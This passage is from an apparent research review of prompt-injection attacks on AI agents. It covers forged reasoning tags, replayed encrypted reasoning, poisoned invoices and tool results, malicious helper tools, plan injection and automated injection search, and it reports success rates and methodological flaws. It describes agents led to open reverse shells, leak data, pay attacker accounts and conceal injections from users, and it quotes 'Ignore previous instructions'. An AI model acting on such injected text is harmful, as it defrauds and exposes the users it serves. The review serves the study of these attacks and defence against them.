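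All these models date from 2025. According to the write-up, the leading closed models now mostly resist forged reasoning, apparently because they have learned to distrust reasoning that doesn't sound like theirs. Ye and colleagues regard this as a poor substitute for recognising the source. A model that can't use tags to identify forged reasoning has to be suspicious of its real reasoning too, which makes its written reasoning a less reliable guide to what it will do. If it worked, training models to identify the source of text by its tags would avoid this problem.

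Role confusion also happens without an attacker. The write-up describes a known pattern in which Claude writes something that sounds like a user's command and later treats it as one. The invoice assistant could write its own approval for a payment this way, which is another reason for the payment software to check with the clerk directly.

### Does the style matter more, or the tag?

Illendula, Livingston and colleagues (2026), in *I Think, Therefore I Attack*, tested newer open-weight models and got different results. In their main experiment, an agent had to summarise a business document that contained an injection. The attacker wanted the agent either to open a connection that let an outsider run commands on its machine (a reverse shell) or to add a backdoor to a company's code and upload the result.

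Because anyone can run an open-weight model, the attacker can collect samples of its reasoning in advance. Illendula and colleagues openly asked each target model to carry out the malicious tasks and recorded its reasoning. They put this text into the document, with or without reasoning tags around it. For comparison, they also tried reasoning from the other model, and instructions in a user's voice that presented the task as a security exercise. They ran each combination 50 times, for a total of 1,200 runs. The table gives the success rates for the reverse shell first, then the backdoor.

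| Inserted text | MiniMax-M2.5, tags | MiniMax-M2.5, no tags | GLM-5.2, tags | GLM-5.2, no tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5's reasoning | 42% / 50% | 8% / 10% | 0% / 2% | 0% / 0% |
| GLM-5.2's reasoning | 20% / 14% | 6% / 2% | 16% / 0% | 2% / 0% |
| User-style instructions | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

People read every transcript and counted an attack as successful only if the agent completed all of it. They also noted whether the agent's final answer mentioned the injection. Agents nearly always told the user about user-style instructions but usually didn't mention forged reasoning, so anyone who read only the final answer wouldn't know about the attack. Tags had the largest effect on whether the agent mentioned the injection when GLM-5.2 was given a document containing MiniMax's reasoning. On the reverse-shell task, the agent failed to mention it in 92% of runs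 with tags and 22% without.

Text that sounded like the model's reasoning worked better than text that sounded like a user, as in the experiments by Ye and colleagues. But the comparison exaggerates the effect of style. Illendula and colleagues acknowledge that the recorded reasoning also contained the target's own plan for the task, which may have made the attack easier.

The papers seem to conflict over how much tags matter. Ye and colleagues found that style matters more. On MiniMax-M2.5, however, adding tags to the same text raised the success rate about fivefold. The target's plan was present with and without the tags, so it can't explain the increase. Neither style nor tags did much alone on this model. Text in the model's own style but without tags succeeded at most 10% of the time, and putting tags around user-style instructions never worked.

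Much of the conflict comes from a difference in who wrote the tags. Ye and colleagues changed the tags around a whole message, which the program sets and an outsider cannot alter. Illendula and colleagues left those tags alone and typed reasoning tags inside the document. A typed tag is another claim about where the text came from, like the word "User:" in front of a command, which also worked. On this reading, the papers agree that the official tag gives weak protection against cues the attacker controls, including typed tags.

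The software that ran MiniMax-M2.5 may instead have turned the typed characters into the model's real reasoning marker, in which case the attacker had in effect forged that marker. The fivefold increase would then be due to a fault in the software around the model, which a developer could fix by neutralising such markers in documents.

Differences between the models probably account for some of the rest. In a separate experiment, Illendula and colleagues sent 6,000 short direct-injection prompts containing forged thoughts to three models that were supposed to protect a customer database. Typed tags raised the leak rate from 3.8% to 13.4% on GLM-5.3-Flash and from 9.8% to 13.5% on Qwen3.8-27B, but made no clear difference on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next (11.8% without tags and 10.6% with them). GLM-5.3-Flash had the largest increase even though the GLM-5 models use a different format for their reasoning.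 Illendula and colleagues suggest that the newer models may have memorised the weakness.

This still leaves a large gap between the 56–70% success rate of untagged forgeries in the agent experiment by Ye and colleagues and their 0–10% rate here. The newer models may have learned to resist the attack, and the stricter scoring and harder tasks must also have lowered the rates. The best test would vary the official tag, the typed tag and the style separately on the same model and task. Until then, it seems safe to say that style can override the official tag, but not that typed tags are unimportant. Removing typed tags from incoming documents would have stopped most of the attacks on MiniMax-M2.5, while Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had no extra leaks to stop.

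### Genuine reasoning from another conversation

An attacker who can write to the conversation history can forge the results of actions as well as reasoning. Amit (2026), in *From Recon to Free Flights*, a post for the security company Akamai, describes a fictional travel agent that may book a flight only if the conversation contains a successful payment. The attacker adds a made-up payment result, and the agent skips the payment step. Amit took no measurements, so the example is only an illustration. He recommends that the booking software look up the transaction in its own database.

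Providers protect reasoning better than the rest of the history. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google hide their models' full reasoning, partly so that competitors can't train on it. But the model still needs it at the next step, and the provider may not keep the conversation. The provider therefore encrypts the reasoning and gives it to the customer's program, which sends it back with the next request. The program can't read the encrypted reasoning, and the provider rejects it if the program has changed it.

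The cryptographer Matthew Green found a gap in this protection during a weekend project. *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (Green, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic accepted unaltered blocks in the wrong order, in a different conversation and even from a different customer's account. Green inferred that each company probably used one key for all its customers. In most of his tests, the model showed no sign of having read a block from elsewhere. But in one case GPT-5.5 had reasoned about a social security number, and when Green sent the block containing that reasoning from another account, the model produced the same number without being asked.

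The encryption showed that one of the provider's models had written the reasoning, but not that it belonged to the current conversation. An attacker could therefore get a model to reason its way to a malicious instruction, save the encrypted block, and place it in someone else's conversation history. The attacker doesn't have to imitate any style, because the text is real reasoning under the real tag. Even a model that recognised every role perfectly would accept it. Users and text filters can't read the encrypted block.

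Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, showed that a model can act on reasoning inserted from another model. They had OpenAI's o4-mini reason about backing up every presentation to an outside server, then put that reasoning into a conversation with the newer GPT-5.6 Sol. When they asked GPT-5.6 Sol for a script to add a closing slide to a presentation, the script also uploaded the file.

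In a longer test, a block from Claude Haiku 4.5 was added near the end of a recorded research task. Claude Opus 4.7 continued the task and, after each change, uploaded notes on its methods to the attacker's server. These demonstrations don't include success rates, so they show that the attack is possible but not how reliable it is.

The sender of an invoice can't use this route, because the program inserts the invoice as text in a tool result, not as a reasoning block. The attacker needs access to the stored history, or a victim who downloads and continues someone else's published run. Green also warns developers of chat applications to prevent users from inserting structured data into the conversation, since it could include a reasoning block.

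When Green reported his findings in May 2026, OpenAI told him that it couldn't reproduce them, and Anthropic saw no security implications but said it might add a warning to its documentation. Panfilov and colleagues later reported their own attacks to the providers, who all acknowledged the report. Afterwards the researchers could no longer carry out the same attacks, and by August 2026 new safeguards also prevented them from extracting hidden reasoning as before. This is good evidence that the providers blocked the published attacks, but it doesn't show that every block now works only in its own conversation.

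Panfilov and colleagues recommend binding each reasoning block cryptographically to the user and conversation, or keeping the reasoning on the provider's servers and giving the customer only a reference number. Strict binding could cause problems when a program shortens a long history or switches models mid-task. It also wouldn't help if the model read a malicious instruction during the same conversation, or if forged reasoning came back as ordinary text from long-term memory.

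## How does one poisoned tool result steer the steps that follow?

The sender of an ordinary invoice controls only part of one tool result, but that can be enough to redirect the whole run.

### From a line in an invoice to a fourth payment

Suppose one of this month's three invoices has an extra line at the bottom. The line lists a nonexistent debt of £1,900 from an earlier delivery and gives an account number.

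The assistant opens the invoice, and the line enters the context as part of a tool result. The model then lists four amounts as due, leaving out the detail that only the sender vouches for one of them. From this list, it derives a subgoal that the clerk never set, to draft a payment for the old debt. It calls the payment tool, and the company's own software confirms that the draft exists. This genuine confirmation makes the fourth payment look like an ordinary part of the job. When the assistant asks for approval, its context contains the invoice line, the list, the subgoal and the confirmation, all of which favour paying.

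The model could catch the fraud at several points, most obviously when it looks for an order to match the £1,900. But the invoice line stays in the context, so the attacker gets another chance at every step. Promptfoo's *Persistent Agent Context Injection*, a catalogue entry on the February 2026 preprint *AgentSys*, describes this weakness. A line that had no effect when the assistant opened the invoice may still influence it when it drafts the payments.

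### Commands and false results

The line about an old debt is a false intermediate result rather than a command, and the model revises its own task to fit it. The fraudster could instead have written a command telling the assistant to drop its task and pay £1,900 into the account. That command would conflict with the clerk's request, so a model that has learned to watch for injections could recognise it.

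Hofer and colleagues saw a similar difference among injections from an automated search, and call the two types coercive and exploitative. Coercive injections were written to look like system alerts or the markers that separate parts of the context. A generic override of this kind often worked on the first attempt against Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model. GPT-5 mostly ignored overrides and continued with the user's task.

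The injections that worked on GPT-5 fitted the task. When the user asked the agent to deal with a bill, the injection looked like a bill, with payment details in the usual place. GPT-5 flagged the account number as nonstandard and asked for confirmation, but it still used the attacker's details in the payment. Another injection imitated a notice from the calendar software, saying that the agent had to delete a certain file before it could save any events. The agent deleted the file to finish the user's task.

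A filter can search for text that tells the agent to override its instructions, but a false bill contains the same kind of text as a real one. Exploitative injections like this are also harder to write because the attacker has to know roughly what the agent will be doing, though the sender of an invoice already knows that.

### Does the risk grow with every step?

If the model makes the wrong decision with probability p each time it reads the injection, and the n decisions are independent, the chance of at least one failure is

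1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a model fails independently at each decision with a probability of 2%, the chance of at least one failure in 30 decisions is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%. After 35 decisions, the chance exceeds one half. To keep the total risk over 30 decisions to 1%, the model could fail only about once in 3,000 decisions. A failure rate that looks good in a test with one decision may therefore be far too high for a long task.

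Independence means that the outcome of one decision doesn't affect the next, which is doubtful here. The same model reads the same injection each time, along with its own earlier response to it. Whether it flagged the old debt as suspicious at step 2 or accepted it, that response is in the context at step 3. Injections also differ in how convincing they are. In the extreme case, 2% of them would fool the model every time and the rest never would. The average failure rate per decision would still be 2%, but the risk of at least one failure over 30 decisions would also be 2%.

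Hofer and colleagues' results on GPT-5 show this kind of clustering. They made four injections for each of 80 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal, and ran each injection six times. With their best method, 4.7% of the runs succeeded. If each of the 24 runs per combination had independently had that chance of success, about 68% of the combinations would have had at least one success, but only 30% did. With injections tailored to a single task, the average success rate was almost the same (4.5%), but only about 14% of the combinations had any success.

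These were separate runs, though, not successive decisions within one run. They show that some tasks are much more vulnerable than others, which makes 45% too high as an average over many tasks. Within a run, dependence between decisions could also help the attacker, because one small mistake (the fourth entry on the list) makes the next one look reasonable. The formula is useful as a warning about long tasks, but 45% is not a reliable forecast.

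### Does it matter where in the run the injection comes?

In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, Rashidi (2026) placed the same injection at different positions in a run. The agent used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and worked on 20 office tasks involving calendars, email, files, permissions and deletions, each with a planned sequence of three tool calls. An attack counted as successful if the attacker's target, such as an email address, appeared in the arguments of an action.

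| Tool call with the injection | Runs that reached it (of 20) | Runs that followed it | Success in all runs | Success in runs that reached it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 18 | 12 | 60% | 67% |
| Second | 7 | 4 | 20% | 57% |
| Third | 7 | 2 | 10% | 29% |
| Fourth | 4 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Fifth | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The success rate across all runs is the share that reached the injection multiplied by the share of those in which the agent followed it. Most of the fall from 60% to 20% happened because fewer runs reached the injection. In one task, for example, the user asked about the week's meetings. The agent answered from the calendar and never opened the contacts, which contained the injection, so it never had to resist the attack.

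Among the runs that reached the injection, the attack also succeeded less often when the injection came later. Rashidi suggests that harmless earlier results establish what the task is about, so a late injection seems out of place. But Rashidi also notes that the runs that reach a third call may involve different kinds of task. With only seven runs at each of these positions, the drop from four successes to two is weak evidence for any explanation.

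The zeros at the fourth and fifth calls result from the task design, since no task needed more than three calls. Only five runs reached those positions, because the agent chose to make extra calls, so the zeros don't show that an agent becomes safe after its third step. A programming error also kept the injection from reaching the agent in five combinations of task and position, which Rashidi counts as cases where the agent never reached the injection.

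Depth offers the invoice assistant little protection, because it has to open the invoices to do its job, and they arrive with its second tool call, right after the mailbox search. In Rashidi's file tasks, the agent also had to read the file at the second call. Injections at that call succeeded in three of four tasks, compared with two of four at the first call. Rashidi recommends cleaning at least the first tool result, where 12 of the 18 successes occurred, and also the second for tasks that involve files. Rashidi acknowledges that an attacker who knew that only the first result was cleaned would put the injection in the second.

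Claude Haiku 4.5 followed none of the injections at any position. But when the injection was at the first call, nine of the 20 runs, including all four deletion tasks, used no tool and so never read it. An agent that avoids injections by not using its tools isn't much use. The other 11 runs called a tool and didn't follow the injection, which is better evidence of resistance, although 11 failed attacks in a row are still compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about a quarter.

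Wording seemed to matter too. On GPT-4o-mini, with the injection at the first call, a plain note asking for the extra action succeeded in 5 of 20 tasks. An urgent notice from a supposed authority succeeded in 12, and text that announced a new operating mode succeeded in 15. With 20 runs per version, no version's success rate differed significantly from that of the authority notice. All of these injections were explicit commands, and Rashidi didn't test injections that continue from what the agent has just done.

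Rashidi's results on turn limits contradict each other. According to the abstract, the attack's success rate stays stable whether the agent may take three, five or seven turns, and the results table gives 60%, 60% and 65% for injections at the first call. But an overview diagram in the same paper gives 10%, 65% and 65%, with a note that a limit of three blocks the attack. The 60% figure for three turns is more likely to be right, because the breakdown for that limit lists 12 successes in 20 runs, along with 7 cases of resistance and 1 run that never reached the injection. The diagram may be left over from an earlier draft. Even if the stable figures are correct, they come from tasks that rarely took more than three calls. A turn limit might matter more on long tasks, where it would reduce the number of times the model reads the injection.

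### Attacks that need several steps

An attacker who controls several tool results can gradually lead the agent to a harmful action. *AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of gradual attacks, with 644 test cases in 28 simulated environments. Of the five types of attack it covers, two have the user as the attacker and a third works through the agent's long-term memory. The other two, task injection and objective drifting, work through tool results during a single task.

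In task injection, the attacker divides the malicious task into tool calls and invents steps to connect them to the user's task. In one example, the user asked the agent to read a web page. The page directed the agent to a colleague's inbox for codes it supposedly needed. A message there led to the attacker's website, which returned an error message and presented adding a stranger to the company's Slack as the fix. Each step gave the agent a reason for the next, even though the Slack change was unrelated to the user's request.

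Objective drifting steers an agent without openly commanding it to do anything malicious. For example, a shopping agent told to choose cheap products reads descriptions and search results that promote something else, such as a brand. No single description looks like an attack, but together they change how the agent chooses.

Jiang and colleagues used GPT-5.1 to plan the attacks and another model, with its safety training removed, to write the injected text and revise it based on what the agent did. Task injection could take up to 5 turns and objective drifting up to 15. For comparison, they tried instructing the agent, in a single fixed message, to do the attacker's task first.

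| Agent's model | Single fixed message | Task injection | Objective drifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 81.9% | 93.1% | 92.2% |
| GPT-4o | 62.5% | 79.9% | 79.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.1% | 21.5% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 41.0% | 43.1% | 15.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 5.3% |

GPT-5.1 almost never obeyed the single message, but a series of injections succeeded ten times as often. It changed its objective in nearly three quarters of the drifting cases. This fits what Hofer and colleagues saw on GPT-5, where injections worked only if they went along with the task. Gemini 3 Flash, by contrast, followed open commands more often than it drifted. The columns measure different harms, since buying a more expensive product is less serious than giving a stranger access to Slack. Jiang and colleagues report an overall average of 69.9% for GPT-5.1, but its five results average 60.2%, so the reported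 figure is either wrong or uses an unstated weighting.

Besides being longer than the single message, the series of injections let the attacker adapt the text and tell a better story, so Jiang and colleagues varied the number of turns separately. On GPT-4o, the success of task injection rose steadily to about 80% at five turns, while on Qwen-3 it levelled off at about 90% after three. Extra rounds of revising the text helped less. The rise with more turns is consistent with the exposure arithmetic but doesn't test it directly, because the attacker wrote new text at each turn and the arithmetic is about a model rereading the same text. The attacker in these tests could also do much more than someone who sends one invoice, since they controlled a web page, a message and a website, and could watch the agent react.

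### A tool that joins every run

An attacker can rely on a malicious tool more than on an invoice, because the tool can run whenever a popular tool does. Li and colleagues, whose malicious helper tools came up earlier, call this attack cross-tool harvesting and polluting (XTHP).

Researchers collected 281 tools from LangChain and Llama-Index and could set up 66 of them for testing. Their program, Chord, used GPT-4o to write malicious helpers for each of the 66 and gave them to a test agent. Chord then ran five tasks with a helper meant to run just before the real tool and five with one meant to run just after. When a helper ran in fewer than three of its five tasks, Chord rewrote the helper's description and tried again.

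The helpers entered the workflows of 50 tools, collected data in 48, and falsified data in 45. A tool counted if the attack succeeded in at least one of five rounds, so these are counts of tools that are vulnerable at all. But the success rate was usually high among the 50 affected tools. For the median tool, the helper ran before it in all five rounds, and after it in 60% of rounds on LangChain and 80% on Llama-Index.

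One of their examples poses as a validator for financial data and adds 10% to every share price. The agent receives an ordinary-looking number from a tool it chose, so the result contains no foreign instruction to detect. In one test run, a falsified input turned a question about Netflix shares into one about Nike. In the accounts department, the malicious supplier number formatter could return a different supplier's number. The order lookup would then return a genuine order from the wrong company, and step 3 would use that order in its comparison. To harvest data, a helper can request more information than it needs, such as the user's current address to "validate" a location.

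Li and colleagues suggest that models with stronger reasoning are more vulnerable because they understand how the helper relates to the real tool. When they tried the LangChain helpers on other models, the helper ran before the real tool in 75.2% of cases on GPT-4o, 57.9% on GPT-OSS-120B and 25.9% on Llama-4-Scout. This trend is weak evidence for their explanation. Llama-4-Scout often made invalid tool calls, which would make attacks fail as well as ordinary tasks, and Chord had developed the helpers using GPT-4o.

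### Injections written by a program

Attackers can automate the search for wording that works. Hofer and colleagues adapted two automated methods from research on jailbreaking and tested them in AgentDojo, which simulates office software, a bank, a travel service and a Slack workspace. An attack counted as successful only if it changed the simulated environment as intended, for example if the agent sent money.

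The first method, GCG, requires the model's weights. It puts 30 tokens around the attacker's command and repeatedly replaces them, using gradients to find replacements that make the desired reply more likely. The result is mostly gibberish. The second method, TAP, only needs to query the agent. An attacker model writes several injections, a judge model scores the agent's responses, and the attacker model improves the most promising injections.

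TAP succeeded in 45.2% of runs on Qwen3-4B, compared with 24.1% for GCG. Both figures are for injections that the program had optimised across a range of tasks, without access to the exact request. Replacing tokens at random worked about as well as using gradients, so having the weights gave the attacker little advantage. To use TAP, the invoice sender would need a copy of the assistant, or something close to it, to test injections on.

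The 4.7% success rate on GPT-5 also came from TAP, with GPT-5 itself as the attacker model. With the weaker GPT-5-mini as the attacker, the success rate was only 0.4% on GPT-5 and 10.7% on Qwen3-4B. Testing with a weak attacker model can therefore make an agent look much safer than it is. Sometimes the attacker models refused to help, and some of the injections they wrote included a warning to the agent that it was reading an injection.

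TAP had some success on GPT-5, but none of its general-purpose injections worked in the travel service, which Hofer and colleagues had left out of the optimisation. GPT-5 also often asked the user for more details when it read an injection, which gave the user a chance to notice the attack. GCG injections developed on Qwen3-4B worked in 22–36% of runs on larger Qwen models, but in under 2% on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The best result on another company's model was 7.7%, on Gemini 2.5 Flash. An attacker who can't query the target model is therefore at a considerable disadvantage, at least with this method.

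### Payloads on the open web

In April 2026, Google and the security company Forcepoint published the results of searches for injections on public websites. Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive that collects 2–3 billion pages a month. According to SecurityWeek, Google looked for known injection patterns and then used Gemini and human reviewers to remove false positives. There were many, because research papers and security blogs quote injections to explain them. Google left social media for a separate study.

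Many of the remaining injections were pranks, attempts to promote a site in search results, or requests to leave the page alone. Others tried to steal data or delete the user's files. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that malicious injections grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, a relative increase that could reflect a small number of pages. In a passage quoted in Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*, Google considered the file-deleting injection unlikely to succeed. It attributed most of what it found to individual site owners who seemed to be experimenting or joking.

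Forcepoint found one payload containing a complete PayPal transaction with step-by-step instructions for agents that can make payments, and another meant to direct payments to a donation link. According to Help Net Security, neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, although Forcepoint saw the same templates on several sites and suspected organised tooling.

A payload on a web page shows that someone tried an attack or wanted to see what would happen, but not that an agent obeyed it or that anybody lost money. The searches could also miss attacks. They relied on recognisable phrases such as "Ignore previous instructions", so they would mostly miss false results like the £1,900 debt, and they couldn't cover private mailboxes. The findings are probably better evidence about crude injections than about the kind that worked on GPT-5.

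In July 2026, Manifold Security showed that any extension in a user's browser could exploit Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. The assistant starts one of nine built-in tasks when the user clicks, but it didn't check whether a person had made the click (Constantin, 2026, *AI agent security*). Another extension could forge that click with six lines of code and have the assistant read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and calendar. This happened silently if the user had turned on the mode that lets the assistant act without asking.

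This attack works on a real product, but the forged click reaches the assistant as a request from the user, not as a poisoned tool result. A model that ignored every instruction in a web page would therefore still carry out the request. The attack also requires the victim to have installed the extension. Manifold's demonstration shows that someone could read a user's mail this way, but it doesn't establish that anyone has done so.

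## What happens when the plan itself is altered?

A poisoned tool result works only if it makes the model depart from its plan. An attacker who alters the stored plan doesn't need that to happen, because the altered step is already in the plan. When the invoice assistant reaches "Compare them with the orders", it starts comparing without reconsidering whether it should, because it treats that decision as already made during the planning stage.

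Changing one step can also redirect the steps after it. Suppose someone changes step 1 from searching for this month's invoices to searching for overdue notices. The assistant then opens different attachments, looks up different orders and drafts different payments, even though the wording of steps 2 to 5 hasn't changed. If a separate executor receives only the current subtask, it can't compare that subtask with the clerk's request.

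Plans probably steer later steps more strongly in some systems than in others. Agent-E's planner keeps returning to its plan, whereas other agents write a plan once and leave it in the history. *Plans Fade Fast* (2026) describes a way to measure the effect of a plan in the history. The researchers ask an agent for a plan, record the run, replay the same actions and observations without the plan, and compare the model's internal states in the two versions. They caution that removing the plan also shortens the history and shifts the position of every later token, so a difference doesn't prove that the plan's content mattered.

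### Editing the plan and misleading the planner

People use "plan injection" for two attacks that require different access. In the notation used earlier, an attacker who edits the plan turns the context into

c\* = (p, d, k, h, P ⊕ δ),

where δ is the inserted text. An attacker who misleads the planner never touches P. They corrupt something the planner reads, such as the external data d, and the model writes the bad plan itself:

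P\* = planner(p, d ⊕ δ, k, h).

An attacker needs access to the program's working data to edit the plan. Misleading the planner can be as easy as sending an email, but the email has to be in the model's context before the model writes or revises the plan. The invoice assistant writes its first plan before it opens any mail, so a fraudster can only influence revisions. A program could detect an edited plan by comparing it with a protected copy of what the planner wrote, but this check would accept a misled planner's plan because the two would match.

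Outside text can reach a planner in several ways. *SPA* (2026) points out that a malicious tool description can bias the plan before any tool has run. *Breaking Planner Integrity Boundary* (2026) describes an attack on agents that act in a physical or simulated environment. Their planner reads a text description of the objects around the agent, how they relate, what the agent can do with them, and how the last action went. The attacker writes the malicious goal into this description as ordinary facts about the environment rather than as a command.

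### Editing a web agent's plan

Patlan and colleagues edited Agent-E's plan. Browser-use has no separate plan, so they edited its stored history instead. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, did the planning in Agent-E and chose the steps in Browser-use. The researchers tried three kinds of insertion.

- An unrelated step has no connection to the user's task, such as sending the user's address to a website during a recipe search.
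- A task-aligned step shares the task's topic, such as recommending a particular grocery app for the ingredients.
- A chained insertion adds steps that supply a reason. The agent looks for nearby restaurants that serve the dish, looks up the user's address to find the closest one, and then sends the address to the attacker's site.

The linking steps serve the same purpose as those in Jiang and colleagues' task injections, where a mailbox search can connect adding a calendar event to sending an email.

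Patlan and colleagues tested four attack goals on Agent-E, using 15 tasks per goal and planning five runs per task. When the attacker's steps were aligned with the task, the agent expressed the attacker's chosen opinion in 94.7% of runs, promoted a product in 78.7%, leaked personal data in 35.6% and gave a false factual answer in 18.7%. Steps unrelated to the task never produced a leak or a false answer, but they still led the agent to express the chosen opinion in 70.7% of the runs with that goal.

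When a question asks for an opinion, no web page has a correct answer that could contradict the plan. In one case, the inserted step named Rebecca Black's song "Friday" as the most influential tech product, and the agent repeated it. On factual questions, the agent could find the right answer while browsing. The invoice assistant's comparison of account numbers is also factual, so an attacker who can edit the plan would probably do better to delete step 3 than to dictate its result.

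Chaining raised the success rate for privacy leaks from 35.6% to 53.3%. The paper's abstract calls this a 17.7% increase, but it is an increase of 17.7 percentage points, or about 50%. The number of runs is also unclear. A rate of 35.6% is impossible with 75 runs, but both rates fit 45 runs, with 16 and 24 successes. If there were 45 runs of each kind, the difference is only eight runs and could be chance. A second set of 45 browsing tasks provides better evidence. There, chained insertions succeeded about twice as often as task-aligned ones, at 46% against 20.6% on Agent-E and 63% against 31% on Browser-use.

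Agent-E's planner resisted crude insertions because it checks each step against the user's task. For example, it drops a step that sends an address to a website during a recipe search. But the check covers only relevance. The plan doesn't record who added each step, so the planner can't distinguish a plausible insertion from a step it generated, and the chained version also supplies a reason to continue. To support this explanation, Patlan and colleagues measured similarity in meaning and found that chained insertions were close to both the user's task and the attacker's goal. However, they plotted only the first fifth of the second task set, and the plot doesn't show that the planner relies on similarity.

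Unrelated insertions succeeded in 19% of runs on Browser-use, which has no planner to check them. This suggests that a separate planner helps, but the attacks also differed in that one altered a history and the other a plan.

Patlan and colleagues also report that plan injection succeeded up to three times as often as comparable prompt injections, but only on agents with defences. On unprotected agents, both kinds of attack leaked data in over 80% of runs. The defences were tags around web content, an instruction to treat tagged text as data, and safety rules in the system prompt. These made prompt injections much less effective, even when the attacker placed one in every retrieved page, but a single edit to the plan still worked in 46% of runs on Agent-E. The tags didn't cover the plan, so the comparison is partly between a defended input and an undefended one.

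Another language model wrote the insertions for the browsing tasks after seeing what the agent had done so far, which is more than most attackers could see. Patlan and colleagues also mention early experiments in which stronger reasoning models seemed to resist the insertions better, but the team didn't test this thoroughly.

### Misleading the planner

In *PlanFlip*, Wang (2026) tested what happens when false text that looks like a tool result or a retrieved document reaches the planner before it writes the plan. A planner wrote the steps, an executor carried them out with simulated tools, and a critic judged whether the result still fitted the goal. One model played all three roles in each run. Wang tested nine models on financial reporting, medical information, coding and travel planning, in 3,479 runs.

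| Attack | What the false text supplies | Example for the invoice assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Goal substitution | A different goal | The clerk really wants to settle old debts |
| Priority inversion | A step that must come first | A policy check requires a new first step |
| Context pollution | False facts | A supplier has changed banks |
| Role confusion | A new role for the agent | The assistant may now approve payments |

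Wang's "role confusion" means giving the agent a false job description, not a model's confusion about who wrote a text.

To express how far an attack spreads, Wang defines cascade amplification as the share of plan steps that differ from the clean plan:

κ = (number of positions i where sᵢ ≠ sᵢ\*) / n,

where sᵢ is a step in the attacked plan, sᵢ\* is the step at the same position in the clean plan, and n is the number of steps. The paper equates κ with another measure, StepShift, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one plan into the other, divided by the length of the longer plan. The two measures can give very different results, as the invoice assistant's five-step plan shows.

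| Change to the plan | κ | StepShift |
|---|---|---|
| Step 3 becomes "Accept the bank details on the invoices" | 1/5 = 0.2 | 1/5 = 0.2 |
| Step 5, asking for approval, disappears | 1/5 = 0.2 | 1/5 = 0.2 |
| A new step appears before step 1 | 5/5 = 1 | 1/6 ≈ 0.17 |
| Steps 1 and 2 become one step, "Search for and open the invoices" | 5/5 = 1 | 2/5 = 0.4 |

Neither measure tracks harm. The first two changes remove the assistant's protection against fraud but score only 0.2. The last change only combines two steps, yet it has the highest StepShift in the table and a κ of 1.

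Wang also overstates the difference between planning attacks and tool-result attacks. According to *PlanFlip*, an injection into one tool call changes at most one step, so κ can't exceed 1/n, whereas a planning attack can change every step. But in a planning loop, one tool result can influence every later step, as the false debt of £1,900 did. Any tool result can also reach the planner when it revises the plan.

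### Are more capable models easier to mislead?

Wang reports the highest attack success rate, 68%, for GPT-5, and concludes that capability makes a model more vulnerable. Wang suggests that stronger models follow instructions more closely, including false ones that look official. This may be true, but the success rate can't show it, because *PlanFlip* counts an attack as successful when the critic reports that the plan has drifted or become unsafe. A critic that detects more problems therefore makes its model look more vulnerable.

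This is nearly the opposite of the attacker's goal in Wang's threat model, which is to change the plan as much as possible while the critic still reports that all is well. GPT-5's critic objected to 90% of the goal substitutions, a poor result for the attacker. The paper also gives a success rate of 100% for runs without a critic, but the stated formula should give zero for those runs because there was no critic to report a deviation.

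GPT-5's critic also reported deviations in 52% of travel-planning runs and 17% of financial-reporting runs that had not been attacked. Wang treats these reports as false alarms but doesn't subtract them from the success rate.

A model rarely writes the same plan twice, even in clean runs. Wang's main results don't correct for this, but the appendix includes results for clean runs. The table gives simple averages across the four scenarios and, for attacked runs, the four attacks. These averages differ slightly from Wang's headline figures, which seem to weight the scenarios by their number of runs.

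| Model | Critic reports deviation, attacked | Critic reports deviation, clean | StepShift, attacked | StepShift, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 69% | 18% | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-Plus | 52% | 0% | 0.59 | 0.07 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 42% | 2% | 0.57 | 0.11 |
| Grok-3 | 41% | 7% | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| o1 | 37% | 0% | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 31% | 7% | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 2% | 0.54 | 0.23 |
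| Llama-3.3-70B | 0% | 0% | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 0% | 0.00 | 0.00 |

GPT-5's plans differed by 0.55 under attack and by 0.35 without one, so the attack added about 0.2, less than for six of the other eight models. For priority inversion in financial reporting, the attacked plans differed by 0.35 and the clean ones by 0.34, so there is no sign that the attack changed the plan's structure. Subtracting averages is crude, and a small change can matter more than a large one, but these results don't support the claim that GPT-5 was the easiest model to mislead.

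The classification of models has the same problem, because a model counts as resistant only if its StepShift is exactly zero. If a model ignored every attack but worded its plans slightly differently each time, and its critic correctly reported no deviation, *PlanFlip* would count the attacks as successful and undetected.

Only DeepSeek-R1 counts as resistant. Wang credits its written reasoning, but o1 also reasons before it answers, and its critic reported deviations in 37% of attacked runs. DeepSeek-R1's StepShift is zero in every scenario, with and without an attack, even though the planner's setting normally produces some variation. The model may have written identical plans every time, but a fault in reading or storing its plans could have produced the same zeros. One of Wang's defences compares a plan with one from a different model. It flagged all of DeepSeek-R1's attacked plans, as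 it would if those plans were empty.

There is better evidence that the false text led planners away from the user's goal in at least some runs. Wang had two judge models score how well plans from GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B fitted the original goal. Clean plans averaged 1.00, while attacked plans that the critic had accepted averaged 0.80 for GPT-4o and 0.68 for Llama-3.3-70B. One judge was Llama-3.3-70B, which makes it less independent than Wang claims, though the two judges agreed closely.

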